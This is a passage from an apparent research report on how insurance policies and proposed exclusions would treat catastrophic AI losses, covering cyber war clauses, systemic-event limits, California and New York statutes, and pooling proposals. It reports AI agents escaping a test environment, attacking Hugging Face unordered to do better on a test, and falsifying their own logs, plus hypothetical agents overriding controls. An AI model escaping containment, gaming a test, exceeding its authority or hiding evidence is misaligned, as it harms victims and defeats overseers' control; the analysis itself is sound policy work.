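| AI-run cyberattack ordered by a state | May pay for damaged property or data | May pay for injuries | Pays unless the exclusion applies | War and state-backed attacks | A state was responsible, and the attack was part of a war or seriously harmed a country |
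| Attack by an AI agent that no one ordered | May pay for damaged property or data | Uncertain for the company that ran the agent | Probably pays the victim | Intentional acts, against the company that ran the agent | The company expected or intended the harm |
| Failure of a widely used model | Does not pay for an outage | Pays for injuries caused by wrong answers | Pays only if it covers system failure at a supplier | Infrastructure failure | The model's provider counts as infrastructure |

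### An epidemic or a reactor accident

If an engineered virus forced a restaurant to close, most American courts would reject the restaurant's claim for lack of physical damage, as they did with closures in 2020. If the restaurant could show damage, its insurer would cite the virus exclusion and would have to prove only that a microorganism caused the loss. ISO's filing for that exclusion mentioned anthrax, which had been sent through the American mail in 2001, so the drafters probably had deliberate releases in mind.

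The virus exclusion might matter more than it did for COVID-19. If a designed pathogen made buildings unusable for months, some owners could probably show physical loss, and their claims would then depend on whether their policies excluded viruses, as most do. British disease extensions would seldom help, because their lists would not include a new disease. If terrorists released the pathogen, the US federal terrorism scheme would not restore the cover, because it follows the terms of the underlying policy.

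Liability insurers are more exposed, because people who fell ill might sue the laboratory that made the pathogen or the AI company whose model gave the advice. A general liability policy covers injuries caused by an "occurrence", roughly an accident, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The AI company would not have intended the harm, so its insurer's most obvious defence would be the communicable disease exclusion, an optional clause that the policy might not include. Unlike people who caught COVID-19, these victims could probably trace an unusual strain to its maker, but they would also have to prove that the model's help mattered and that the company had been careless. The policy limit would cap the insurer's loss, however many people sued.

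A reactor accident would leave less room for argument. If an AI system running a reactor's cooling pumps misread a sensor and the core overheated, the neighbours' property insurers would have to prove contamination to apply the nuclear exclusion, but not why the pumps had stopped. The neighbours would claim instead on the reactor's pool policy and then on the other reactor owners' contributions, as they would after any other reactor accident.

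The pool policy would also protect the company that supplied the AI, so the company would lose little if its ordinary insurer refused to cover the neighbours' claims. If the same software had blown up a chemical plant, the company would have had only its own insurance and assets to pay claims. The pool policy would also not protect the company if the reactor were overseas, and its ordinary policy would exclude all nuclear harm there.

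### A cyberattack ordered by a state

AI agents could make it harder for insurers to exclude a state-backed cyberattack, because the insurer has to prove who was responsible and the agents could hide the evidence. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face spent days developing tools to falsify their own activity logs. An insurer that could not prove who had launched such agents would have to pay the claim.

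A policyholder might also argue that the agents had exceeded their orders. Suppose a government tells its agents to disable a rival's railways, and they also shut down a software company that supplies hospitals elsewhere, which no official had chosen as a target. The insurer would probably still win, because London's cyber war clauses do not require the state to have chosen each victim. The insurer's case would be harder if the agents had turned on the government that launched them.

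American property and liability insurers would find it harder than cyber insurers to deny claims, because they would have to prove warlike action by a military force. A railway could therefore probably claim for passengers' injuries under its liability policy. Many property policies written in London exclude cyberattacks whether or not a state ordered them.

### Hugging Face and the attack that nobody ordered

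In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several AI models, including one it had not released, with their usual guardrails off. Agents running on those models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, found Hugging Face users' login details and broke into the company's systems. Rosanes reports that 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have been trying to do better on their test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026).

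No state was behind the attack, so a cyber insurer could not rely on the exclusion for state-backed attacks. It might argue that no insured event had occurred. Rosanes writes that most current policies require the event to involve an unauthorised human or malicious code deployed by a human. But Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) argues that typical policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gained it.

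Neither article quotes a policy, and Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim that might settle the matter. Stewarts represents policyholders, but its reading is more convincing for any policy worded simply as "unauthorised access", because an agent that logs in with stolen credentials has no permission. If a policy requires a human attacker, the insurer would not need an exclusion to reject the claim, because the victim has to prove that the event falls within the basic cover.

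Some other exclusions, such as the standard marine cyber clause, apply only if someone meant harm. If an AI agent disabled a ship's steering to complete an unrelated task, the insurer might struggle to prove that anyone meant harm.

The company that runs a rogue agent may find it harder to claim on its insurance than the victim does. Stewarts explains that the company's cyber policy will not automatically pay for attacks on other people. Its errors and omissions policy generally requires a wrongful act, so a claimant would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the attack. Its general liability policy covers injury and property damage, which usually do not include stolen data.

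The insurer might also cite the exclusion for intentional acts. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so an agent's decision to attack should not count as the company's. That seems right for a first escape. But American general liability policies also exclude harm the policyholder "expected", and a company that had already seen its agents break out of a test would find it harder to say it had not expected another escape.

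How a policy counts events could matter as much as any exclusion. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company 200 times, causing $50,000 in losses each time, and the company's policy has a $5 million limit and a $100,000 deductible per event. If the break-ins count as one event, the loss is $10 million and the insurer pays its $5 million limit. If they count as 200 events, each loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

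### Attack or system failure?

Cyber policies usually distinguish an attack from a system failure. In an attack, someone gets into a computer without permission or infects it with malware. In a system failure, the computer stops working for another reason, such as a faulty update. Nearly all cyber policies cover attacks, but system failure is often an optional extra with a lower limit. Unlike an all-risks property policy, a cyber policy lists the events it insures, so an event that fits neither definition isn't covered even if no exclusion applies.

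An AI agent can cause a loss that fits neither. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent had permission to be there, at least at first. The systems may also have worked as designed, so it is hard to call the loss a system failure.

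The company's best argument is that the result was a data breach, whatever caused it. Morgan Lewis' *When a cyber loss has no conventional hacker* (2026) suggests that existing cyber policies may pay if an autonomous system causes a covered event, such as a breach or a network interruption. If the agent had instead moved money to the wrong account or ordered a million unwanted parts, the company would probably have to claim on its crime or professional liability insurance.

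The same distinction affects London property policies that cover fires after computer errors but not after attacks. If an AI agent acting without orders overheated a factory's machinery, the owner would want to call it an error, but the owner's cyber insurer might pay only if it was an attack.

### When a model that everyone uses fails

A cloud outage is the closest precedent for the sudden loss of a widely used AI model. On October 20, 2025, an accidental fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's database services disrupted more than 80 Amazon cloud services, according to Tokio Marine HCC's *Top 10 cyber incidents 2025*.

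A business that lost income because its AI supplier went down could not claim on its property policy, since nothing would be physically damaged. It would need a cyber policy with dependent business interruption cover, which pays for lost income when a supplier's systems fail, and the cover would have to include failures not caused by an attack. The insurer Chubb suggests that brokers ask whether a client has this cover in case an AI vendor fails.

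Many cyber policies exclude failures of outside infrastructure, such as power, telephone and internet services. An insurer might argue that an AI model that thousands of companies depend on is infrastructure too. The insurer would have to prove this, and a court would probably reject the argument if the policy listed only utilities and telecommunications.

If the cover did apply, an outage that cost 100,000 policyholders $150,000 each would produce $15 billion of claims. Reuters cites Munich Re's estimate that the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

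A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers could be worse for insurers than one that stops running. Suppose an update causes a model to misstate drug doses in software that thousands of pharmacies use. Each pharmacy's liability insurer could face injury claims, and the war, nuclear and disease exclusions would not apply.

### How cyber insurers are changing their policies

Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Reuters. QBE's global head of cyber calls AI "a risk amplifier" and says QBE's policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That would help a company whose network an AI agent shut down, but it leaves open whether losses are covered when there is no conventional incident. MSIG's head of cyber for North America says insurers will need to keep reviewing their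 wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

Beazley has gone further. In mid-September it launched an endorsement confirming that its cyber policy covers attacks involving AI, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, pointed out that the endorsement left open how the policy treated a customer's own AI. A week later Beazley added cover for income lost when a customer has to shut down a badly performing AI system, and for unintentional breaches of regulations through the use of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026).

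These additions cover some losses that involve no attacker, but they do not seem to cover injuries to other people. Beazley had also introduced cover earlier in the year for physical damage from malicious cyber incidents, but an AI agent that wrecked equipment while trying to finish a task might not count as malicious.

Coalition (2024), another cyber insurer, issued an endorsement that expanded the definition of "security failure or data breach" to include cases in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail. The wording does not appear to require a human attacker, so it would probably apply to the agent that exposed its own company's data.

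From January 2027 the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small American businesses a separate policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without approval. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy may cover injuries and property damage as well as the business's own costs. Some other AI policies would be less useful after an escape like the one in July. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some cover only models the customer has declared, and only when they are used for their declared purpose.

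Some insurers are also discussing new exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that one idea concerns events in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. To cover that loss, a company would need a liability or professional policy without an AI exclusion.

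## Can catastrophic AI be defined as an excluded peril?

None of the AI exclusions described so far singles out catastrophes, so an insurer that wanted to exclude only catastrophic AI losses would have to write its own definition. It could borrow from California and New York, which have defined catastrophic AI risk by statute, or from cyber insurers, who set special terms for events that hit many customers at once. None of these definitions works well as an exclusion by itself. A combination could work in a narrow set of cases, but insurers would still be exposed to the failure of a model that thousands of businesses use, a risk that a limit on payments handles better than an exclusion.

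### What a workable exclusion needs

When a claim arrives, the insurer has to be able to prove that the exclusion applies. This is easier with the nuclear exclusion, because a workshop's fissile material can be weighed, than with the cyber war clauses, because a government can hide its part in an attack.

An exclusion must also preserve cover for ordinary losses. The London market's 2020 disease clause does not, because read literally it removes cover for a fire that breaks out during a pandemic.

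Finally, an exclusion should fit the cover that replaces it. The nuclear exclusion removed cover that a reactor's pool policy already provided, so the reactor's neighbours could still claim compensation. Catastrophic AI has no such pool, so an exclusion written today would leave a gap unless the insurer sold the cover back.

### Any use of AI

The simplest approach is to exclude AI altogether, as W. R. Berkley does by barring claims over any "actual or alleged use" of it. Big “I” cites a Bain & Company estimate that 95% of American companies use generative AI, so an exclusion like this could affect almost every business policy. If a bakery used a chatbot to write a wet-floor sign and a customer misread it and slipped, the insurer could refuse an ordinary injury claim because AI had some part in it.

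Defining AI more carefully doesn't solve this. California's law defines AI as any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". That probably includes a spam filter and a thermostat that learns when people are at home.

Insurers could reply that use of AI is fairly easy to prove, and that a bakery could buy back cover for its harmless uses. But proof will get harder as software companies build AI into ordinary products, because a business may not know whether its accounting software uses a model. Even if businesses bought back cover for every harmless use, the insurer would still need to define the catastrophic uses that remained excluded.

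### Deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same requirements. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss. A frontier model is, roughly, one of the largest general-purpose AI models. The loss must come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The model must also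 have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law requires both the large loss and one of these acts. An insurer that copied a summary instead of the law's text could write a much wider exclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the loss and the acts as if any one of them were enough. On that reading, an AI agent escaping its test environment would meet the definition even if it hurt nobody.

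California and New York have both changed the number of victims in their legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, put New York's threshold at 100 deaths and California's at 50. New York's governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, that aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses California's threshold. Legislators chose these numbers to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, so an insurer can't use them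 to judge which losses it can afford.

If the threshold were used as an exclusion, one more serious injury could end all coverage. Suppose a company has a $10 million liability policy and its AI system causes an accident. The insurer would pay up to $10 million if 50 people were seriously injured, but nothing if 51 were. Neither law defines "serious injury", so the insurer would have reason to argue that a broken wrist counted as the 51st, and the victims' lawyers would have reason to argue that it did not.

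The threshold also counts everyone's losses, not just those of the insurer whose solvency is at risk. A $1.2 billion fire at a chip factory would exceed the threshold, but 60 insurers sharing it equally would pay $20 million each, which large insurers could manage. If a faulty model cost 10,000 customers of one insurer $50,000 each, that insurer would owe $500 million because the exclusion would not apply.

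Lost income may not count as damage under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the final one refers only to property, tangible or intangible. An outage that cost businesses billions in lost sales without damaging property would probably fall outside the definition.

The threshold is based on deaths and dollars, which can be counted, and an official could do the counting, as the US Treasury secretary does when certifying an act of terrorism. No official has that job for AI. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, which a victim's insurer could not use to prove anything about a particular claim. A developer's own insurer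 could demand a copy of the report, but a developer would have a strong reason not to report an incident if it could lose its cover by doing so.

### Loss of control

An exclusion for loss of control would come closest to what makes AI different from other software. Laws in California and New York both use the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" without defining control. Both require developers to report any loss of control that causes a death or bodily injury, however few people it affects.

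A definition based on loss of control most obviously fails when a model does what its user asks. If a model helps someone with a pathogen at their request, the user never lost control of it. The insurer might argue that the model evaded its developer's control, because the developer had trained it to refuse. But then any user who tricked a chatbot into writing something forbidden would also have caused a loss of control. The definition would also cover trivial errors, such as a scheduling agent ignoring a user's cancellation and double-booking a dentist.

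Proof would also be difficult, because the insurer would need to know what the agent had been told, what it was allowed to do and what it did. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an agent's own logs may not be reliable evidence.

Drafters could list checkable facts instead of using the word "control". For example, the exclusion could apply if an agent kept working for an hour after a person ordered it to stop, used login details that nobody had given it, or copied itself to an outside computer. Pollution insurers did something similar when they defined "abrupt" by a number of days. Such a list makes proof easier, but an agent could cause a disaster by doing something that isn't on it.

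### Computing power and the developer

Like the weight of fissile material, the computing power used to train a model is known before an accident. California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later training, so a model built with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed the threshold if its developer used another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to improve it.

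An exclusion based on computing power could easily miss a smaller model that is just as dangerous. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The law also covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. A model trained solely on genetic sequences to design proteins would probably not count, however much computing power its developer used. If computing power were the only condition, an exclusion would also apply to ordinary uses of a frontier model, such as a florist writing a newsletter.

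The business making the claim usually can't check how much computing power was used to train the model, because it buys the model as a service. Even developers may have to estimate. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to keep a memorandum of their "computing assumptions". By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify that a model meets it. Insurers could adopt that definition along with any later changes, as the nuclear exclusion did with the Atomic Energy Act. Each policy would need to use the version in force when the policy starts, or a regulator could change a customer's cover halfway through the year.

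An insurer could instead apply the exclusion only to large frontier developers' policies. Both states define such a developer as one whose annual revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, which an insurer could check from company accounts. But the exclusion would protect only the developers' insurers. If a developer's model failed, its customers' insurers would still receive claims.

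Trout and colleagues recommend closing that gap by excluding losses caused by failures of AI model suppliers, at least for now, because insurers cannot yet cover such losses safely. They report that three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments. Excluding supplier failures would therefore remove much of the AI cover that businesses want, including cover for a defect that harmed only one business. The exclusion would suit insurers better than businesses unless it applied only when many businesses were affected.

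### Many policyholders at once

Some cyber insurers already set special terms for losses that affect many customers. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021), a summary of an optional endorsement, divides cyber incidents into "Limited-Impact Events" and "Widespread Events". It gives four kinds of widespread event, with examples:

| Kind of widespread event | Chubb's example |
|---|---|
| Attack through trusted software | NotPetya, 2017 |
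| Attack using a severe flaw that only criminals know about | Hafnium, 2021 |
| Attack using a severe flaw that is already public | An attack on a provider of managed security services, 2021 |
| Any other widespread event | A cloud outage in Virginia, 2020 |

The endorsement lets customers choose how much cover to buy for these widespread events instead of excluding them, much as a building owner may buy separate earthquake cover. The schedule in Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management* (2022), a British policy, lists a separate limit, excess (deductible) and coinsurance percentage for each kind of event. The coinsurance percentage is the customer's share of the loss that remains after the excess.

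Terms based on how widespread a loss is can apply whether or not AI was involved, and the insurer doesn't have to work out how a model reasoned or who built it. If one faulty model causes thousands of companies to lose their data, the loss is widespread for the same reason that NotPetya was. But the terms depend on what happened to other people, which a customer can't know or control. A flower shop that loses $8,000 because of an outage at its supplier has an ordinary small claim, yet its cover may be lower because other people lost money on the same day.

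Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, an interview with the head of its cyber business, describes a systemic event as one that "impacts multiple entities in a single act", which could mean as few as two companies. Westchester, another Chubb business, uses "systemic" for an exposure that could affect many clients and "catastrophic" for one that has caused large losses for many of them. An exclusion for systemic exposures could therefore apply to any flaw in popular software, even if it harmed only one company, while an exclusion for catastrophic losses could not apply until the insurer knew how many others had suffered losses.

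Chubb's endorsement deals with part of that delay. Until someone determines that an incident is widespread, money spent responding to it doesn't reduce the widespread-event limit, and the customer doesn't have to return it.

Slow failures are harder to classify. A model that gave slightly wrong drug doses for six months would harm many businesses, but it is unclear whether that is "a single act". Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify when several AI losses count as one. Chubb's British policy combines claims that share "the same originating source or cause". If that source were "the same model", unrelated errors such as a misquoted bank loan and a wrong dose could become one event. If it were "the same defect", someone would have to identify the defect, which may be very hard in a system whose behaviour no programmer wrote line by line.

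### Is AI a peril or an instrument?

Radiation damages things in a way that an expert can detect, so an insurer can tell that a nuclear loss has occurred. AI has no comparable physical effect. It can contribute to a fire, a theft, an epidemic or a libel, and a warehouse that burned because of an AI system looks like any other burned warehouse. On this view, AI is an instrument in many losses, and trying to exclude it is like trying to exclude electricity.

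Chubb takes a similar position in its 2026 report on cyber claims, describing AI as "a multiplier across existing perils" that does not create entirely new categories of claim. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) contrasts AI with finance, health care and property damage, where risks tend to fall into a few recognisable categories. Its examples of AI harm across borders range from a chatbot that falsely linked an Australian mayor to bribery to military systems that escalate a conflict by themselves. An insurer would struggle to write one exclusion that treated both sensibly.

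One objection is that electricity and software were just as hard to separate from the losses they caused, yet insurers managed. They handled the two differently. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity, which is a precedent for testing equipment and continuing to insure it. With software, insurers excluded particular failures and uses, such as the year 2000 date fault or the malicious use of a computer. The date fault was much easier to define than a catastrophic AI failure because insurers knew in advance what would go wrong and on which day.

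Cars better support the view that an instrument can be excluded. A car can be involved in an injury, a fire, a robbery or a shooting, as in *Partridge*, yet home policies have long excluded liability arising from motor vehicles. The exclusion causes little trouble in most cases because drivers have car insurance. Insurers also exclude war, which isn't a physical peril either, since a bomb destroys a house by blast and fire.

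Being an instrument doesn't prevent AI from being excluded. But it does mean the insurer can't rely on physical evidence and must define the AI's part in the loss, which makes disputes more likely. Without separate AI cover, comparable to car insurance for drivers, each dispute would decide whether the policyholder receives anything.

### Excluding a cause or capping an event

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 cyber customers, each with a $5 million limit, and a faulty update to a shared model costs each of them $3 million. The insurer owes $6 billion. An exclusion would reduce that to zero, but each customer would have a strong reason to sue, because defeating the exclusion in court would be worth $3 million. With a $500,000 limit for widespread events, the insurer would pay $1 billion, and each customer would have $2.5 million at stake in a dispute over the definition. A customer that lost only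 $300,000 would have no reason to dispute it, because it would be paid in full either way.

A cap can work with a vaguer definition than an exclusion can. It also lets an insurer sell cover without knowing how bad the worst event could be. Chubb cites a GAO report that put the possible loss from one systemic cyber event at between $2.8 billion and $1 trillion. No insurer can sensibly price unlimited exposure to that range, but an insurer with a $500,000 cap per customer can calculate its maximum loss by multiplying the cap by its number of customers.

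A limit on each policy still lets the insurer's total exposure grow with every customer it adds. A cap on the total paid for one event would prevent this. If the insurer capped payments at $500 million per event, 2,000 customers sharing that equally would receive $250,000 each. Congress put a cap of this kind in the original nuclear liability scheme. Private customers would find such a policy hard to use, because none could know how much cover it had until all the others had claimed.

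Chubb would rather have reinsurers bear part of that uncertainty by covering an insurer's losses from a single event above an agreed amount. Most cyber reinsurance gives the reinsurer a fixed share of premiums and claims, usually up to a cap, which leaves the insurer with any losses above it. Chubb's proposal would still need a definition of one event, but any dispute over it would be between the insurer and the reinsurer and need not delay payment to the customer.

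Even Chubb's widespread-event cover excludes war and infrastructure failures outright. The British policy defines infrastructure to include power, water, internet providers and payment platforms, but it insures cloud services and software supplied online as a separate category. An AI model that a business used online under a written contract would probably belong in that category, so Chubb could not easily call it infrastructure under this policy.

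### A sample clause

An insurer that still wanted an exclusion could combine several of the definitions above. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any insurer:

A policy could exclude loss caused by a "runaway AI event", defined as a single incident that meets three conditions. First, the incident involved an AI model that was a "frontier model" under California law on the day the policy began. Second, the model did something that nobody responsible for it had authorised, or carried on for more than an hour after such a person ordered it to stop. Third, as a result, within 60 days, more than 50 people died or spent a night in hospital, or property worth more than $1 billion was destroyed, whoever owned it. The insurer would have to prove all three. Until it did, it would pay claims and defence costs as usual, and it would not ask for them back.

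Suppose that 300 food warehouses use the same AI agent to run their refrigeration. During a hot weekend the agent, instructed to cut electricity bills, overrides the temperature controls. Food worth $400 million spoils, some of it reaches shops, and 70 people are hospitalized. The warehouse owners claim for the food on their property policies, and the people who fell ill sue the owners.

The insurer would first have to show that the agent ran on a frontier model. The supplier isn't a party to the policy and may not have published how much computing power it used. If the agent passed simple decisions to a smaller model, the insurer would also have to show which model overrode the controls.

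Authorisation would cause the most trouble. The owners would say that they had told the agent to save electricity and had given it access to the controls, so everything it did was authorised. The insurer would reply that nobody had authorised it to spoil the food. A court that reads exclusions narrowly might well side with the owners. But an owner who had expressly forbidden the agent to touch the temperature controls could not argue this and could lose its cover. The clause would leave the more careful business worse off, as the AI exclusion did in the factory fire example.

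The parties would also disagree about whether there was one incident. The agent made a separate decision at each warehouse, and no single warehouse put more than 50 people in hospital. The insurer would point to the shared software and want wording like Chubb's "same originating source or cause". The number of patients would be uncertain too, because some infections take weeks to appear. If 48 people had been to hospital by the 60th day and the other 22 fell ill later, the exclusion would not apply.

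The promise to pay in the meantime would matter most to the warehouse owners, who need money to replace their stock. An insurer would probably want to delete that promise. By the time the 60 days were up, the insurer might have paid for all $400 million of food, and the exclusion would save it only the slower injury claims. But without the promise, owners could wait months for a decision, as Merck would have under London's 2021 cyber war clause.

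If the food had spoiled because an outage at the model's supplier stopped the refrigeration, the clause would not apply, because the model would not have done anything. The insurer would owe the same $400 million unless the policy had a lower limit for widespread events.

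## What do researchers conclude from these precedents for AI?

Most researchers who draw on these precedents want AI companies to buy catastrophe insurance, backed by an industry pool and perhaps the government. They usually take nuclear power as their model. Much of the work comes from Cristian Trout, who published two short papers as an independent researcher in 2024 and now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. The main critic is Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, who questions whether AI has any equivalent of the reactor operator.

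### One liable company, with compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the use of a weapon such as a pathogen, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer of the AI model would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. They could sue only the developer, and the law would cap what it owed.

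Trout would hold AI developers liable because they can prevent these accidents most cheaply. Making them the only liable party would also reduce insurers' total exposure, since one accident could not lead to claims on several companies' policies. The nuclear pools were worried about such multiple claims in 1958.

A liability cap need not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $500 billion of harm, its victims can recover at most $50 billion. Trout would set the cap well above developers' likely assets and require them to buy insurance. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less business without making them more careful. The $200 billion figure is only an illustration, and no insurer offers close to that much coverage.

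Trout thinks insurance should be compulsory partly because the companies that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful. A premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill. Insurers could also supervise their customers, as American Nuclear Insurers does by inspecting reactors. The mutual that insures nuclear utilities requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute once took those warnings to the company's board and the regulator, which led to both executives' dismissal.

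### Charging for disasters that nobody can insure

In the other 2024 paper, Trout proposes a government AI Disaster Insurance Program for losses too large for any insurer. Developers who trained models above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts thought such a model was. Trout criticises the old nuclear scheme because the government charged a fixed rate per unit of a reactor's maximum power, so careful and careless operators paid the same for reactors of the same size.

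The government would survey independent experts and the developers. Each would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers, and the answers that were more common than the group predicted would earn the most money. People tend to expect more agreement with an opinion when they hold it themselves, so the group usually underestimates how common it is, and an honest answer should score well. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

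Trout's survey method rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest answers can still be inaccurate. The experts who advised Congress in 1957 gave odds of a major reactor accident that differed by a factor of 10,000, and nobody suggests they were lying. A survey like Trout's would probably have found the same range.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If ten developers each gave $1 million to a project, the standard version of the formula would raise its total to $100 million, but if one developer gave $10 million, the government would add nothing. Developers could exploit this by secretly funding each other's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

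The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers the courts. He would let them award punitive damages for harms that indicate a risk of larger, uninsurable ones, so that developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens. Trout replies that this may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that judges and juries would vary widely in their estimates of the larger risk. Developers might also find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their models safer.

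### A requirement too large for ordinary insurers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard if insurers put enough effort into prevention, which depends on what the law requires. Trout compares two possible laws.

| | Law that would achieve little | Law that Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
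| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, with catastrophes often excluded | Named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Whether a captive can provide it | Yes | No |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims data | One specialist insurer covers the whole industry |

From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to sell cover with limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. But Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, and sees that shortage as an opportunity. Developers could form their own mutual insurer, and the government could threaten to force insurers into a pool if they did not. Trout says that American Nuclear Insurers began in much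 the same way, but the nuclear pools of 1956 invited insurers to join, so they are a better precedent for pooling than for forcing insurers to pool.

Trout also uses nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But an insurer that expected to pay its full limit once in 400 years would charge 0.25% of the limit a year, which is also the low end of the bank fees the pools had considered as a guide in the 1950s. The premium may therefore have reflected the cost of keeping money available more than skill in judging reactors.

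The evidence from cyber insurance is also weaker than it looks. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced such attacks well, but most of NotPetya's insured losses fell on other types of policy as silent cover.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that this will be hard but says a government agency would struggle too. Insurers could refuse cover to developers that lacked certain safeguards and charge more to those that deployed their models more widely. Charging by scale would not reward a company for being careful, though it might slow down a reckless one.

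### A government layer, prepared in advance

In their July 2026 blueprint, Trout and colleagues say that insurers could sell businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, but that catastrophes need other arrangements. They discuss four:

- a mutual owned by the leading AI developers
- catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens
- a law that makes the rest of the industry pay when a liable developer cannot
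- a government backstop above the private layers

They expect bonds to provide little, since these make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market. In the meantime, they say, insurers should at least exclude the AI catastrophes that their policies now cover implicitly, so that others see the gap and prepare for it. The 37 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, but most did not have to endorse every claim.

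CSIS proposes that Congress design a backstop now but put it into effect only after a national database of AI incidents has shown what losses to expect. The law would have to state what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. CSIS cites the Merck case as a warning of what happens when nobody settles such questions beforehand. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes licensed private auditors for AI, paid for the research.

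Both proposals describe the Price-Anderson system as three layers, with the government above the insurers and the reactor owners, but large reactors no longer have that government layer. The Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of western Europe, is a closer precedent. According to Tran, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned provides €500 million, and the member states together provide €300 million.

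CSIS also says insurers agreed to cover nuclear, terrorism and pandemic losses only after governments promised to pay for the worst losses. That is roughly true of terrorism after the attacks. But American insurers formed their nuclear pools the year before Congress passed Price-Anderson, and proposals for pandemic backstops failed.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey see less need for such measures. In May 2026 they argued that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never be used and will cost nothing. This overlooks the moral hazard that promising a backstop can create, a criticism that CSIS itself repeats about the American terrorism scheme. Charging for the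 backstop in advance, as Britain does, would answer that criticism better.

### Is AI enough like nuclear power?

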